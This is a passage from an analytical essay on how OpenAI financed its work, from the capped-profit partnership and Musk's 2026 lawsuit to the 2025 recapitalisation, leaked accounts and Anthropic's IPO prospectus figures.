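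Musk preferred to fold OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, argued for this on 31 January. He said that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had spent about $250 million in 2016 without counting compute and might now be spending $500 million a year. He argued that OpenAI could not match that on its existing funding, and that if it kept publishing its research without being able to compete, it would only be helping Google for free. Karpathy also considered an independent for-profit company, but he thought building a product would distract from research and that investors "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions". Tesla, he argued, could pay for AI research out of car sales.

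According to OpenAI, the merger would have brought an immediate budget of a billion dollars, but OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla. The previous autumn, Brockman and Sutskever had also objected that Tesla had a duty to maximize returns for its shareholders, which was not OpenAI's purpose. Musk left the board in February 2018. On 26 December he wrote to the others that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

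### How the capped-profit company worked

Altman had by then found a structure of his own. In March 2018, Zilis described an early version in which four or five large companies would invest for a return of up to 50 times their money. The companies seemed willing mainly because they wanted access to the technology. OpenAI (2019) announced the finished design in *OpenAI LP*, with returns for the first investors capped at 100 times their investment.

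OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share in the profits without managing it. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners. Each limited partner negotiated a separate cap, and OpenAI expected later investors to accept lower multiples because they would take less risk.

Vinod Khosla told Fortune that Khosla Ventures first invested $50 million in OpenAI at a valuation of $1 billion (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘He wanted to be CEO’*). That bought a stake of about 5%, with returns capped at $5 billion. If the stake never changed and OpenAI paid out profits in proportion to stakes, the firm would reach its cap only after OpenAI had paid out about $100 billion in total.

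| Total profits paid out | A 5% share | The investor keeps | The nonprofit gets from this stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $50 million | $50 million | $0 |
| $20 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | $0 |
| $1 trillion | $50 billion | $5 billion | $45 billion |

The cap has no effect until the company has paid out $100 billion, and in practice it would take effect even later, because selling shares to new investors shrinks the existing stakes. If Khosla's 5% had shrunk to 2%, the company would have had to pay out $250 billion first. For any ordinary success, OpenAI LP rewarded its first investors as a normal start-up would. The founders thought an extraordinary success was likely enough to plan for and expected to create "orders of magnitude" more value than they would owe. Investors who doubted this gave up very little by agreeing to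 a cap, which may be why they agreed.

Several rules protected the nonprofit's control. Only a minority of its directors could own stakes in the partnership at one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the Charter came before their financial return. Altman told Musk in 2022 that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it. But OpenAI kept the right to change the structure "as the world changes", so these protections depended on the board's willingness to keep them.

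OpenAI said in the announcement that it would spend the money on cloud computing, AI supercomputers, and attracting and keeping talented people. The partnership directly helped it attract and keep people, because OpenAI could now give staff equity in the organisation they worked for. About 100 people had moved to the partnership by March 2019.

Altman had sent Musk a draft of the announcement five days earlier. It contained the sentence "We haven't been able to raise that much money as a nonprofit", referring to the many billions that OpenAI expected to need. In the published version, OpenAI left this out and argued instead that no existing legal form struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission. Readers in 2019 therefore learned why OpenAI wanted investors, but not what had happened when it asked donors.

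That October, Altman said more directly at a conference that OpenAI would probably "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised". Vanian (2019) compared this with United Way, a charity that says it raises $4.6 billion a year. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in cash in July. OpenAI had agreed to run its projects exclusively on Microsoft's cloud, so Microsoft could expect to get much of the money back as revenue.

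### Objections in 2019

The day after the announcement, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan recorded the arguments in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*. He wrote that many critics felt betrayed because they had valued OpenAI as the one well-known laboratory free of commercial pressure. They asked what would prevent a second change of structure, and whether the 100-times cap might later rise to 1,000 times. They also feared that directors who owned stakes would use their wealth to influence directors who did not.

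OpenAI's voting rules partly addressed the last worry. Its answer to the others was much weaker, since it offered only the nonprofit's control and its own assurance that it was committed to the mission "legally and personally". The critics could not have known that the cap had already doubled from 50 to 100 between Altman's first sketch and the launch. The worry about further changes proved justified when OpenAI removed the caps in its 2025 restructuring.

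Defenders mostly started from the belief that AGI might arrive soon, in which case OpenAI needed expensive hardware to have any influence over it, and investors needed a reason to pay. Irpan found the decision consistent with that belief and cautiously approved of it, although he put the chance of AGI by 2045 at only 10%. He thought the two sides were talking past each other. The critics understood the argument but did not think OpenAI believed it, and suspected that OpenAI was using AGI as a cover for the ordinary aim of staying solvent. Ben Recht, a professor at Berkeley, called the organisation a "weird Silicon Valley vanity project".

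The emails show that the critics were mostly wrong about the founders' sincerity. The founders wrote to one another about AGI, and the danger of one person controlling it, in much the same terms they used in public. But they also discussed their own financial returns, which the announcement presented only as a way to recruit.

### What the founders told the jury in 2026

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly, and Microsoft of helping them. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to award more than $130 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. His lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos. On this argument, a charity may own a business, but the business may not take what the donors paid for.

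Altman testified that the Dota victory had convinced the founders that they needed far more computing. After Musk stopped his quarterly donations, Altman and Brockman raised about $50 million from charitable givers, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), but the mission needed hundreds of millions and then billions. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Altman called a for-profit structure the only way to raise enough. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pointed out that Stanford University had raised $3 billion in donations. Altman replied that he did not believe he could have raised $200 billion for a nonprofit through philanthropy.

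The $200 billion is the value on paper of the stake that OpenAI's nonprofit now holds in the company, after investors paid for the work. Molo asked whether donors would have paid for that work, and the sums at issue in 2018 were a small fraction of $200 billion. Stanford isn't a close comparison either, because a long-established university can ask many thousands of former students for donations.

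Sutskever told the jury, "To make progress in AI, you need a big computer," reasoning from the size of the brain, which has a hundred billion neurons. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) also quotes Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who said that what OpenAI wanted, mainly giant data centres, was "very capital-intensive", and that most of his colleagues had doubted OpenAI's claims.

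Brockman also maintained that the for-profit had been necessary, but Musk's lawyers had his journal. After he and Altman assured Musk in November 2017 that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, Brockman wrote there that if they adopted a corporate form three months later, "then it was a lie". In another entry he called it "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit without Musk, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

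Musk did not deny that AI was expensive, and his emails would have made that difficult to deny. He told the jury that he left after the others decided on a for-profit and would not give him a fair share of it. His dispute was therefore much more about honesty and control than about whether donations were sufficient, and nobody at the trial had a strong reason to investigate how much donors might have given.

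On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. They answered only the questions about timing. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims against OpenAI and Microsoft "as untimely" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal. The court did not decide whether the founders had broken a promise to donors or whether they had needed investors.

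All of these witnesses had something to gain. Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth roughly $30 billion, and he had put in no money of his own, according to Sherwood News. Sutskever said his stake was worth about $7 billion, Bloomberg Law reported in 2026. Altman held shares in companies that did business with OpenAI, including Cerebras, the chip start-up in the 2017 plan. Musk owned a competitor. Khosla, who said of OpenAI's turn to investors that "there was no other source", is one of the investors.

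### Which steps the evidence supports

The high cost of frontier AI is the best-supported part of the capital argument. Musk and Karpathy both believed the cost would be high when they were trying to take OpenAI elsewhere, and Musk's email about billions a year went against his own interests before a jury in 2026. It is less certain how soon OpenAI would face those costs. Nine days before that email, Altman had told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years even if it grew aggressively.

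The founders mostly assumed that their mission required them to be at the frontier. OpenAI's 2018 Charter says the organization must be at the cutting edge because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. But it also counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others build safe AGI, and it commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. A smaller OpenAI could have pursued those aims, although it might have had less influence on the leading developers.

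In 2019, investors were willing to put in money despite the caps and the nonprofit's control, but the first of them were unusual. Khosla, who wanted to strengthen Western AI against China, sent his own backers a letter apologizing for an investment he knew looked foolhardy. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, invested through his charitable foundation. Altman told Musk that all the investors understood they "should never expect a profit". Investors with these motives are somewhat like donors, and some might have given money outright, though probably less of it.

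The claim that donors would not pay has the weakest support. Brockman did ask Marissa Mayer, then head of Yahoo, for a gift in 2015, and Musk said in July 2017 that he would approach wealthy acquaintances at a conference in Sun Valley. In January 2018 Brockman reported an "appetite for donations" and a "very large appetite for investments". None of the released emails describes a campaign for a specific sum that donors refused to provide, and none shows what happened to Karnofsky's possible $100 million.

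On a rough comparison, donors could plausibly have paid for OpenAI's work up to about 2020, and the case for investors becomes strong only after that. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for the whole development of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, cost about $4 million. Even Altman's tens of millions would have covered that. But OpenAI's projected budget for 2022, when it trained GPT-4, was $544 million. The hundreds of millions that Brockman and Sutskever hoped for might have lasted a year at that rate, and the supplier would still have had to build the cluster. OpenAI might have found larger donors once GPT-3 had shown what the method could do, but by then it was no longer relying on donations.

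OpenAI also sought money from the American government. Beginning in 2017, Altman told intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*. When they asked for his source, he replied that he had "heard things". *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the agencies found no evidence of such a project and that one official described the approach as a sales pitch. We can learn little from the officials' refusal about whether a government would have paid for a frontier laboratory, because they were judging a claim about China that Altman could not support.

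## OpenAI from 2023 to 2026: from capped profits to ordinary shares

In 2019 OpenAI expected building AGI to cost about $10 billion in all. By 2024 it was spending more than that in a single year. That December, OpenAI (2024) wrote in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* that it would have to raise more than it had imagined, because large companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. Investors were willing to fund it, it wrote, but at this scale they "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

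Conventional equity means ordinary shares, which entitle each holder to a fixed proportion of profits, however large they grow. Capped claims on profits, like those OpenAI sold in 2019, are hard to value and resell. A cap also costs investors the most when a company succeeds enormously, and backers of start-ups rely on those rare successes to cover their losses on failures. Khosla and Hoffman could accept these terms for the first $100 million or so, but few investors are like them.

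OpenAI planned to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, which would run the business. The nonprofit would no longer control the company, but it would get shares and a staff, and would work on health care, education and science. OpenAI also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission, a rule it had presented as a protection in 2019.

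The nonprofit's control had already proved weaker in practice than in law. In November 2023 the board used its full legal authority to remove Altman as chief executive, but reinstated him before the end of the month after nearly all of OpenAI's employees took his side. Critics attribute the employees' support to their financial stakes, an explanation OpenAI denies.

### Money that depended on the conversion

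OpenAI wrote in a letter to California's attorney general, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), that many potential investors had turned down its recent funding rounds because of its structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it soon. According to press reports, investors could reclaim $26.6 billion. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, could withhold $20 billion if OpenAI missed a deadline at the end of 2025, according to Sherwood News.

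These conditions show that investors wanted the change, but not that they would have refused to invest without it. Anyone putting in billions will ask for better terms if the company seems ready to grant them, and OpenAI had been considering a new structure for months before it signed. The letter does not name any investor who declined.

In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz doubts the threat. Some of these investors had bought in when OpenAI was worth less than $200 billion, and by October 2025 it was worth $500 billion, so he would have been glad to see them ask for their original money back. This is a good argument about the older investments, but the $500 billion price probably assumed that the conversion would go ahead. He also points out that OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors and left the old caps in place. OpenAI's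 December post did not explain why past investors needed better terms than they had agreed to.

Microsoft's existing deal with OpenAI may also have given it leverage. It had invested more than $13 billion since 2019 and reportedly had a claim to about 49% of profits, according to The Decoder. It also had rights to OpenAI's technology and cloud business, and OpenAI needed its agreement to change any of these terms. OpenAI may therefore have removed Microsoft's cap to get its consent, rather than to meet a condition for raising new money.

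OpenAI also exaggerated its past costs in the letter. It told the attorney general that developing GPT-3, released in 2020, had cost "billions of dollars". Cottier and colleagues estimated the hardware cost at about $4 million. OpenAI's own account of its funding up to that point totals roughly $1.3 billion, including Microsoft's first investment, so it could hardly have spent billions on one model.

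### The nonprofit keeps control

In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Attorney General Kathy Jennings began reviewing the plan in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, conducted his own review. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two officials, while OpenAI also credits its talks with civic leaders.

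The nonprofit's promised stake grew during the negotiations. In January 2025, press reports put it at about $30 billion. That matched the lowest premium that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen had suggested the nonprofit was due, according to The Markup (2025). In September, OpenAI's chair promised more than $100 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*), and the final figure was $130 billion. Much of the increase came from OpenAI's rising valuation, but the nonprofit's share of the company also grew, from between 9% and 19% to 26%.

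OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft holds about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. The foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not published how many shares that would be.

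The foundation controls the company through Class N stock, which only it holds. According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), these shares give the foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create other shares that vote on directors. The foundation keeps these rights for as long as it holds the shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up.

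Both attorneys general also required that:

- the company have the same mission as the foundation and use the OpenAI Charter as its guide to carrying it out;
- directors consider only the mission, and ignore shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security;
- a safety committee of the foundation be able to halt the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds;
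- the head of that committee, currently the computer scientist Zico Kolter, stay off the company's board but attend its meetings;
- a second foundation director leave the company's board within a year.

California also requires an annual public report on the mission, regular meetings with officials, and 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control. Bonta relied partly on OpenAI's statement that the terms were financially fair to the nonprofit when he agreed not to object.

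### What the critics say the nonprofit lost

The most detailed criticism is Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a group that includes Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee. The group considers the new structure much better than the December 2024 plan but worse than the 2019 structure, under which the mission came before profit in every decision. Now the mission has that priority only in safety and security decisions. In other decisions, directors weigh it against shareholders' interests. Lobbying, for example, falls outside the rule, although commercial interests and the public mission can easily conflict there.

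The nonprofit also lost its special claim to AGI. OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded it from Microsoft's rights, so a board that believed OpenAI had built AGI could have decided not to sell it. Under the new terms, the foundation can still block an unsafe release but has no general right to decide what happens to AGI.

Seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began. The foundation's power to replace the company's directors means little if its own directors would have to replace themselves. Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The attempt to fire Altman is a counterexample, but its failure supports his broader point that the nonprofit lacked real control.

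Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The foundation owns 26% of the ordinary shares, so removing a director against its wishes would require the votes of about 90% of the remaining shares.

OpenAI replies that its mission to build safe AGI requires it to keep up with companies that have no such mission. In its letter, it cited Meta's plan to spend up to $65 billion in 2025, Google's plan to spend $75 billion, and the $12 billion that Musk had raised for xAI. It argued that ordinary shares would let it attract investors and staff while the nonprofit stayed in charge. Taylor (2025) added in *Built to benefit everyone* that the foundation now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the caps, it might have waited decades for its share of the profits. The foundation has promised $25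 billion for curing diseases and protecting society against AI risks.

In May 2025, Altman gave employees another reason for removing the caps. He wrote that they had made sense when one project seemed likely to dominate AGI, but that many companies were now building it. If he is right, OpenAI is less likely to make the enormous profits that would trigger the caps, so the caps should have bothered investors less. This weakens the argument that OpenAI had to remove them, although investors could still have disliked the complexity or worried that the caps would limit an unlikely but enormous return.

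### What the nonprofit gave up, in a worked example

Outsiders do not know the terms of every investor's cap. The financial columnist Matt Levine estimated that the caps totaled about $272 billion, a figure Mowshowitz uses. If investors and employees were to be paid first, the nonprofit would have received nothing until OpenAI's payouts reached that limit, and everything after it. Under the new structure, the foundation gets 26% from the first dollar.

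| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit under the caps | Foundation with 26% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion | +$52 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion | $0 |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion | −$98 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion | −$468 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $1.3 trillion | −$3.43 trillion |

The example leaves out a stake of about 2% that the nonprofit reportedly held under the old structure. It also leaves out the new warrant, which would matter only around the last row, and assumes that OpenAI sells no more shares.

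At the $500 billion valuation of October 2025, the table suggests that the nonprofit lost about $98 billion. But a valuation averages very different possible outcomes, and the nonprofit's old claim paid most in the best of them. If OpenAI had a three-in-four chance of paying out only $100 billion and a one-in-four chance of paying out $1.7 trillion, the average would still be $500 billion. Under the caps, the nonprofit would get nothing in the first case and $1,428 billion in the second, for an average of $357 billion. Its 26% stake would average $130 billion, so the change would cost it $227 billion. Mowshowitz puts the loss at more than $250 billion and thinks a case can be made for over $500 billion.

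These results depend heavily on the total of the caps. Levine made his estimate before OpenAI raised tens of billions more, and each new investor would have added another capped claim. If the caps totaled twice his estimate, the loss in the two-outcome example would fall to $159 billion, and the foundation would be better off whenever OpenAI paid out less than about $735 billion.

The Economist also reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to raise the caps by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, $272 billion grows to about $1.7 trillion in ten years. If the profits in the good outcome came that late, investors would take almost all of them, leaving the nonprofit's old claim worth very little. The critics' larger estimates therefore hold only if the profits came early or the caps did not rise. OpenAI could settle much of this question by publishing the old caps and the terms of the warrant.

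### What OpenAI spent in 2024 and 2025

In June 2026 the technology writer Ed Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. The figures in the table come from Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue (largely running models for customers) | 2.65 | 7.50 |
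| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 33.98 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

The 2025 accounts show a net loss of $38.5 billion, the figure many headlines used, but most of the difference between that and the operating loss involved no cash. Before the conversion, investors held interests that could turn into shares. Accountants treat some interests of this kind as debts and revalue them as the company's value changes. OpenAI became much more valuable in 2025, so these debts grew, and it recorded a charge of $41.55 billion. With the operating loss and some smaller items, this produced a loss of $60.35 billion. OpenAI then assigned $21.82 billion of that to other owners' interests, which left $38.5 billion. Zitron could not tell how OpenAI had calculated the largest part of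 that adjustment.

The operating loss is a better measure of what OpenAI needed from investors, although it includes staff pay in shares, which uses no cash. Nearly all of the loss came from research and development, without which OpenAI would have lost about $1.7 billion in 2025. Customers' payments covered the service they used, so investors funded almost all the work on new models.

Donors could not plausibly have covered these costs. All the cash donors gave OpenAI in its early years would have paid for less than three days of research at its 2025 rate of spending. By 2025, there was no longer serious doubt that OpenAI needed investors to work at this scale.

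It is less clear whether OpenAI needed to work at this scale. Spending on sales and marketing grew fastest, more than fivefold in a year, while spending on research and development grew about two and a half times. A nonprofit laboratory would not have needed most of the marketing, but it would not have had the revenue either. The accounts lend some support to Epoch AI's estimate of about $5 billion for research compute in 2024, since this is well below the $7.81 billion for all research and development.

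### Microsoft as supplier and shareholder

About half of OpenAI's spending in 2025 went to Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, including $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion for cost of revenue. Cape Fear Advisors calculated in *OpenAI, adding it up* that Microsoft received 55% of OpenAI's research and development spending and 81% of its cost of revenue.

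In that year, Microsoft received more from OpenAI than it had invested in six years. It had to build and run the data centres to earn that money, and its profit margin on the work is unknown. But it could gain from its investment even if OpenAI never made a profit, which a pension fund buying the same shares could not. Microsoft's willingness to invest from 2019 onward is therefore weak evidence of what ordinary investors would have accepted.

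Under the new terms in October 2025, Microsoft exchanged its reported claim on 49% of OpenAI's profits, which was capped, for about 27% of the shares, with no cap on returns. It would receive less of OpenAI's first profits but more if profits became very large. Microsoft also gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Fortune (2025). At the 2025 rate, OpenAI would take more than fourteen years to spend that much.

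Microsoft has never had a vote on the nonprofit's board, though it had an observer there for less than a year, until July 2024. OpenAI wrote in its letter that the two companies negotiate at arm's length and that Microsoft does not control it. That may be correct in law, but OpenAI could not easily have ignored Microsoft's wishes, because it owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of 2025 and relied on it for most of its computing.

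Two shareholders, SoftBank and Microsoft, supplied about 9% of OpenAI's revenue in 2025. SoftBank paid $867 million and Microsoft paid $303 million.

### Commitments and projections that keep moving

OpenAI had signed more than $665 billion of chip and data centre commitments by July 2026, according to a report cited in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). That is about 19 times the revenue it expects for 2026. Its need for outside money depends on how quickly revenue catches up with its spending, and it has changed its forecasts of the gap several times.

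| Date of the forecast | What OpenAI expected |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | About $600 billion for compute to 2030 |
| May 2026 | A cash outflow of $305 billion from 2026 to 2030 |
| By June 2026 | An outflow of $25–27 billion in 2026 and $57–63 billion in 2027 |
| July 2026 | $856 billion for compute and infrastructure to 2030, but an outflow of $278 billion |
| December 2026 | An outflow of $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 |

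Cash burn is the amount by which spending exceeds the money coming in from the business. OpenAI's forecast cash burn to 2030 fell between May and July, even though the compute plan had grown since February. Stan attributes the fall to partners, who pay for much of the construction and expect OpenAI to pay them back over time. The plan also assumes revenue of $350 billion in 2030, about ten times the figure for 2026. Other companies are carrying more of the risk, so the lower forecast doesn't mean that the project has become cheaper.

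OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than the roughly $35 billion it expects in revenue. Spending then sped up in the second half of the year. OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in cash, about 80% more than it forecast earlier, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It had once expected to burn that much only in 2028, according to Pritchard's *OpenAI Reportedly Expects to Burn $45 Billion in 2026* (2026).

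The forecast total for 2026 and 2027 has hardly changed, however. It was between $82 billion and $90 billion in forecasts from the first half of the year, and is now $85 billion. OpenAI has brought spending forward and expects a better 2027 to make up for it. That depends on revenue tripling to about $105 billion, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion. If revenue only doubled in 2027 and costs stayed as planned, OpenAI would need about $35 billion more that year.

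### The slow round at $1.25 trillion

At first, investors responded to ordinary shares much as OpenAI had predicted. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion from Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank and about two dozen others. By June it was valued at $852 billion, Garfinkle (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*.

In September OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion in its next round, at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By late October it had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, with investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue leading the round (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). A week later it cut the target to $20 billion after some investors reduced their share (*OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion*, 2026). Investors sent the first $11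 billion on 6 November. At the start of December OpenAI was still looking for the rest and had given investors more time.

*OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report in which one financial adviser said none of his wealthy clients had shown interest in the round. Existing investors had needed "lots of arm twisting". OpenAI's price looked worse beside that of Anthropic, which had just listed at $1.5 trillion. One investor in both companies thought their valuations should not be within 20% of each other. AI shares were also falling, which would have made any large round difficult.

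Investors reportedly objected to the price and to how much cash OpenAI uses, but none in these accounts objected to the foundation's control or the public benefit form. This supports OpenAI's claim that investors would accept a mission-controlled company if it offered ordinary shares. The objections also show that ordinary shares do not guarantee funding. Amazon and Nvidia, which led the March round, can recover part of their investment through sales to OpenAI. Coatue and wealthy individuals can't, so their willingness to invest may be a better test of what the shares alone are worth.

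OpenAI was not about to run out of money. It ended 2025 with nearly $25 billion in cash. If the March investors have paid in full, it will have more than $110 billion left at the end of 2026, more than twice the forecast outflow for 2027. People close to the autumn round called it an "opportunistic" bridge to a stock market listing, which OpenAI now plans for the first half of 2027.

The years after that are less secure. The July forecast puts the outflow from 2026 to 2030 at $278 billion. Cash at the start of the period, the March round and the first $11 billion come to about $158 billion, so OpenAI would still have to raise roughly $120 billion through a listing, loans or further rounds. Borrowing is expensive for OpenAI because it has no credit rating from the major agencies. Each time it returns for money, investors must again be willing to pay on acceptable terms, which is the fourth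 step of the capital argument, and its computing contracts continue in the meantime.

For now, the term under pressure is the price at which OpenAI sells its shares. To raise $120 billion, it would have to sell just under 10% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 19% at half that valuation. Either sale would reduce the foundation's 26% stake and its share of future profits. The foundation would still appoint the directors through its Class N shares, but the other shareholders could more easily gather the two-thirds vote needed to remove them.

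## Anthropic's prospectus: money raised, spent and promised

Anthropic, which seven co-founders started in 2021, published the prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October 2026 and added newer figures in November. Its accounts are the most detailed public record of what a frontier developer spends, because they give quarterly figures, name the largest suppliers and include payments due as late as 2045. OpenAI's leaked accounts give figures for whole years.

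In its prospectus, Anthropic describes itself as dependent on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", as quoted in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). By the end of June 2026, the company had raised $141.1 billion and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *AI*, a newsletter on the industry (Parekh, 2026). It had used about 7% of the money it had raised and was preparing to raise more.

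### Revenue overtakes the compute bill

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Its revenue in the first three months of 2026 was higher than in all of 2025.

| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| October–December 2025 | 2.04 | 2.96 | 0.69 |
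| January–March 2026 | 4.73 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| April–June 2026 | 11.56 | 5.6 | 2.08 |
| July–September 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | 1.72 |

The last column shows what Anthropic calls compute efficiency, which is its revenue divided by its total bill for compute and infrastructure, including research. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives the ratios for late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Between those two quarters, revenue grew 5.7-fold while the compute bill nearly doubled. The table's compute figures for 2025 are calculated from the ratios, and the one for early 2026 is the first-half total minus the second quarter.

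Investors can use this ratio to see whether sales could pay for the chips. Sales fell short in 2025, but by the spring of 2026 they were twice the cost of the chips, and Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million. A high ratio isn't evidence that frontier research has become cheap, because a developer can raise the ratio by selling more or by cutting research.

Anthropic then returned to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. The prospectus attributes this to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for the company's donation-matching programme. Short-term compute costs much more than the same capacity under a multi-year contract. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that TechCrunch linked the weaker margin to deals with smaller cloud companies, such as Britain's Nscale,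 and thought the problem was more likely to be temporary than lasting.

If the ratio had stayed at 2.08, Anthropic's compute would have cost about $8.2 billion instead of $9.9 billion. If the higher price of short-term compute explains the whole difference, Anthropic paid $5.0 billion for capacity that would have cost about $3.3 billion under long contracts, a premium of about 50%. The true premium could be lower, because Anthropic may also have done more research in the third quarter. Either way, developers have a reason to sign long contracts that is unrelated to research, because those that don't commit early pay more later.

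### Customers now pay for the research

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, mostly for research and development. It estimates that less than a third of that compute spending went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Research and development cost $9.74 billion in total, including researchers' pay. R&D World compares that total with the budgets of the largest drug companies.

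Without that research, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $9 billion in the first half of 2026. So customers paid for nearly all of its research in that period, whereas investors had paid for nearly all of OpenAI's the year before.

Anthropic spends far less on staff than on compute. It spent $1.71 billion on personnel in the third quarter of 2026, up from $489 million a year earlier. Staff made up about 15% of the combined bill for staff and compute, compared with the 29–49% of development costs that Cottier and colleagues estimated for older models. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's compute bill also covers serving customers. About two-thirds of the personnel spending, $1.1 billion, was stock-based pay, which a nonprofit could not offer. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), so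 personnel spending came to roughly $320,000 per employee for the quarter.

The prospectus can also be used to check Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, which were based on press reports. Epoch AI put revenue at $4.5 billion, within 2% of the actual $4.585 billion. Its estimates for research and inference compute add up to $6.8 billion. The prospectus figures imply compute spending of about $5.3 billion in the first, second and fourth quarters. If third-quarter spending was between the second- and fourth-quarter levels, the year's total was between $6.7 billion and $8.2 billion, so Epoch AI's compute estimate was close, though perhaps a little low.

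Epoch AI's estimate of the loss is harder to check. Press reports gave a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, while Parekh gives $7.7 billion. Epoch AI leaves out financing costs and changes in the paper value of debts, which may explain the gap.

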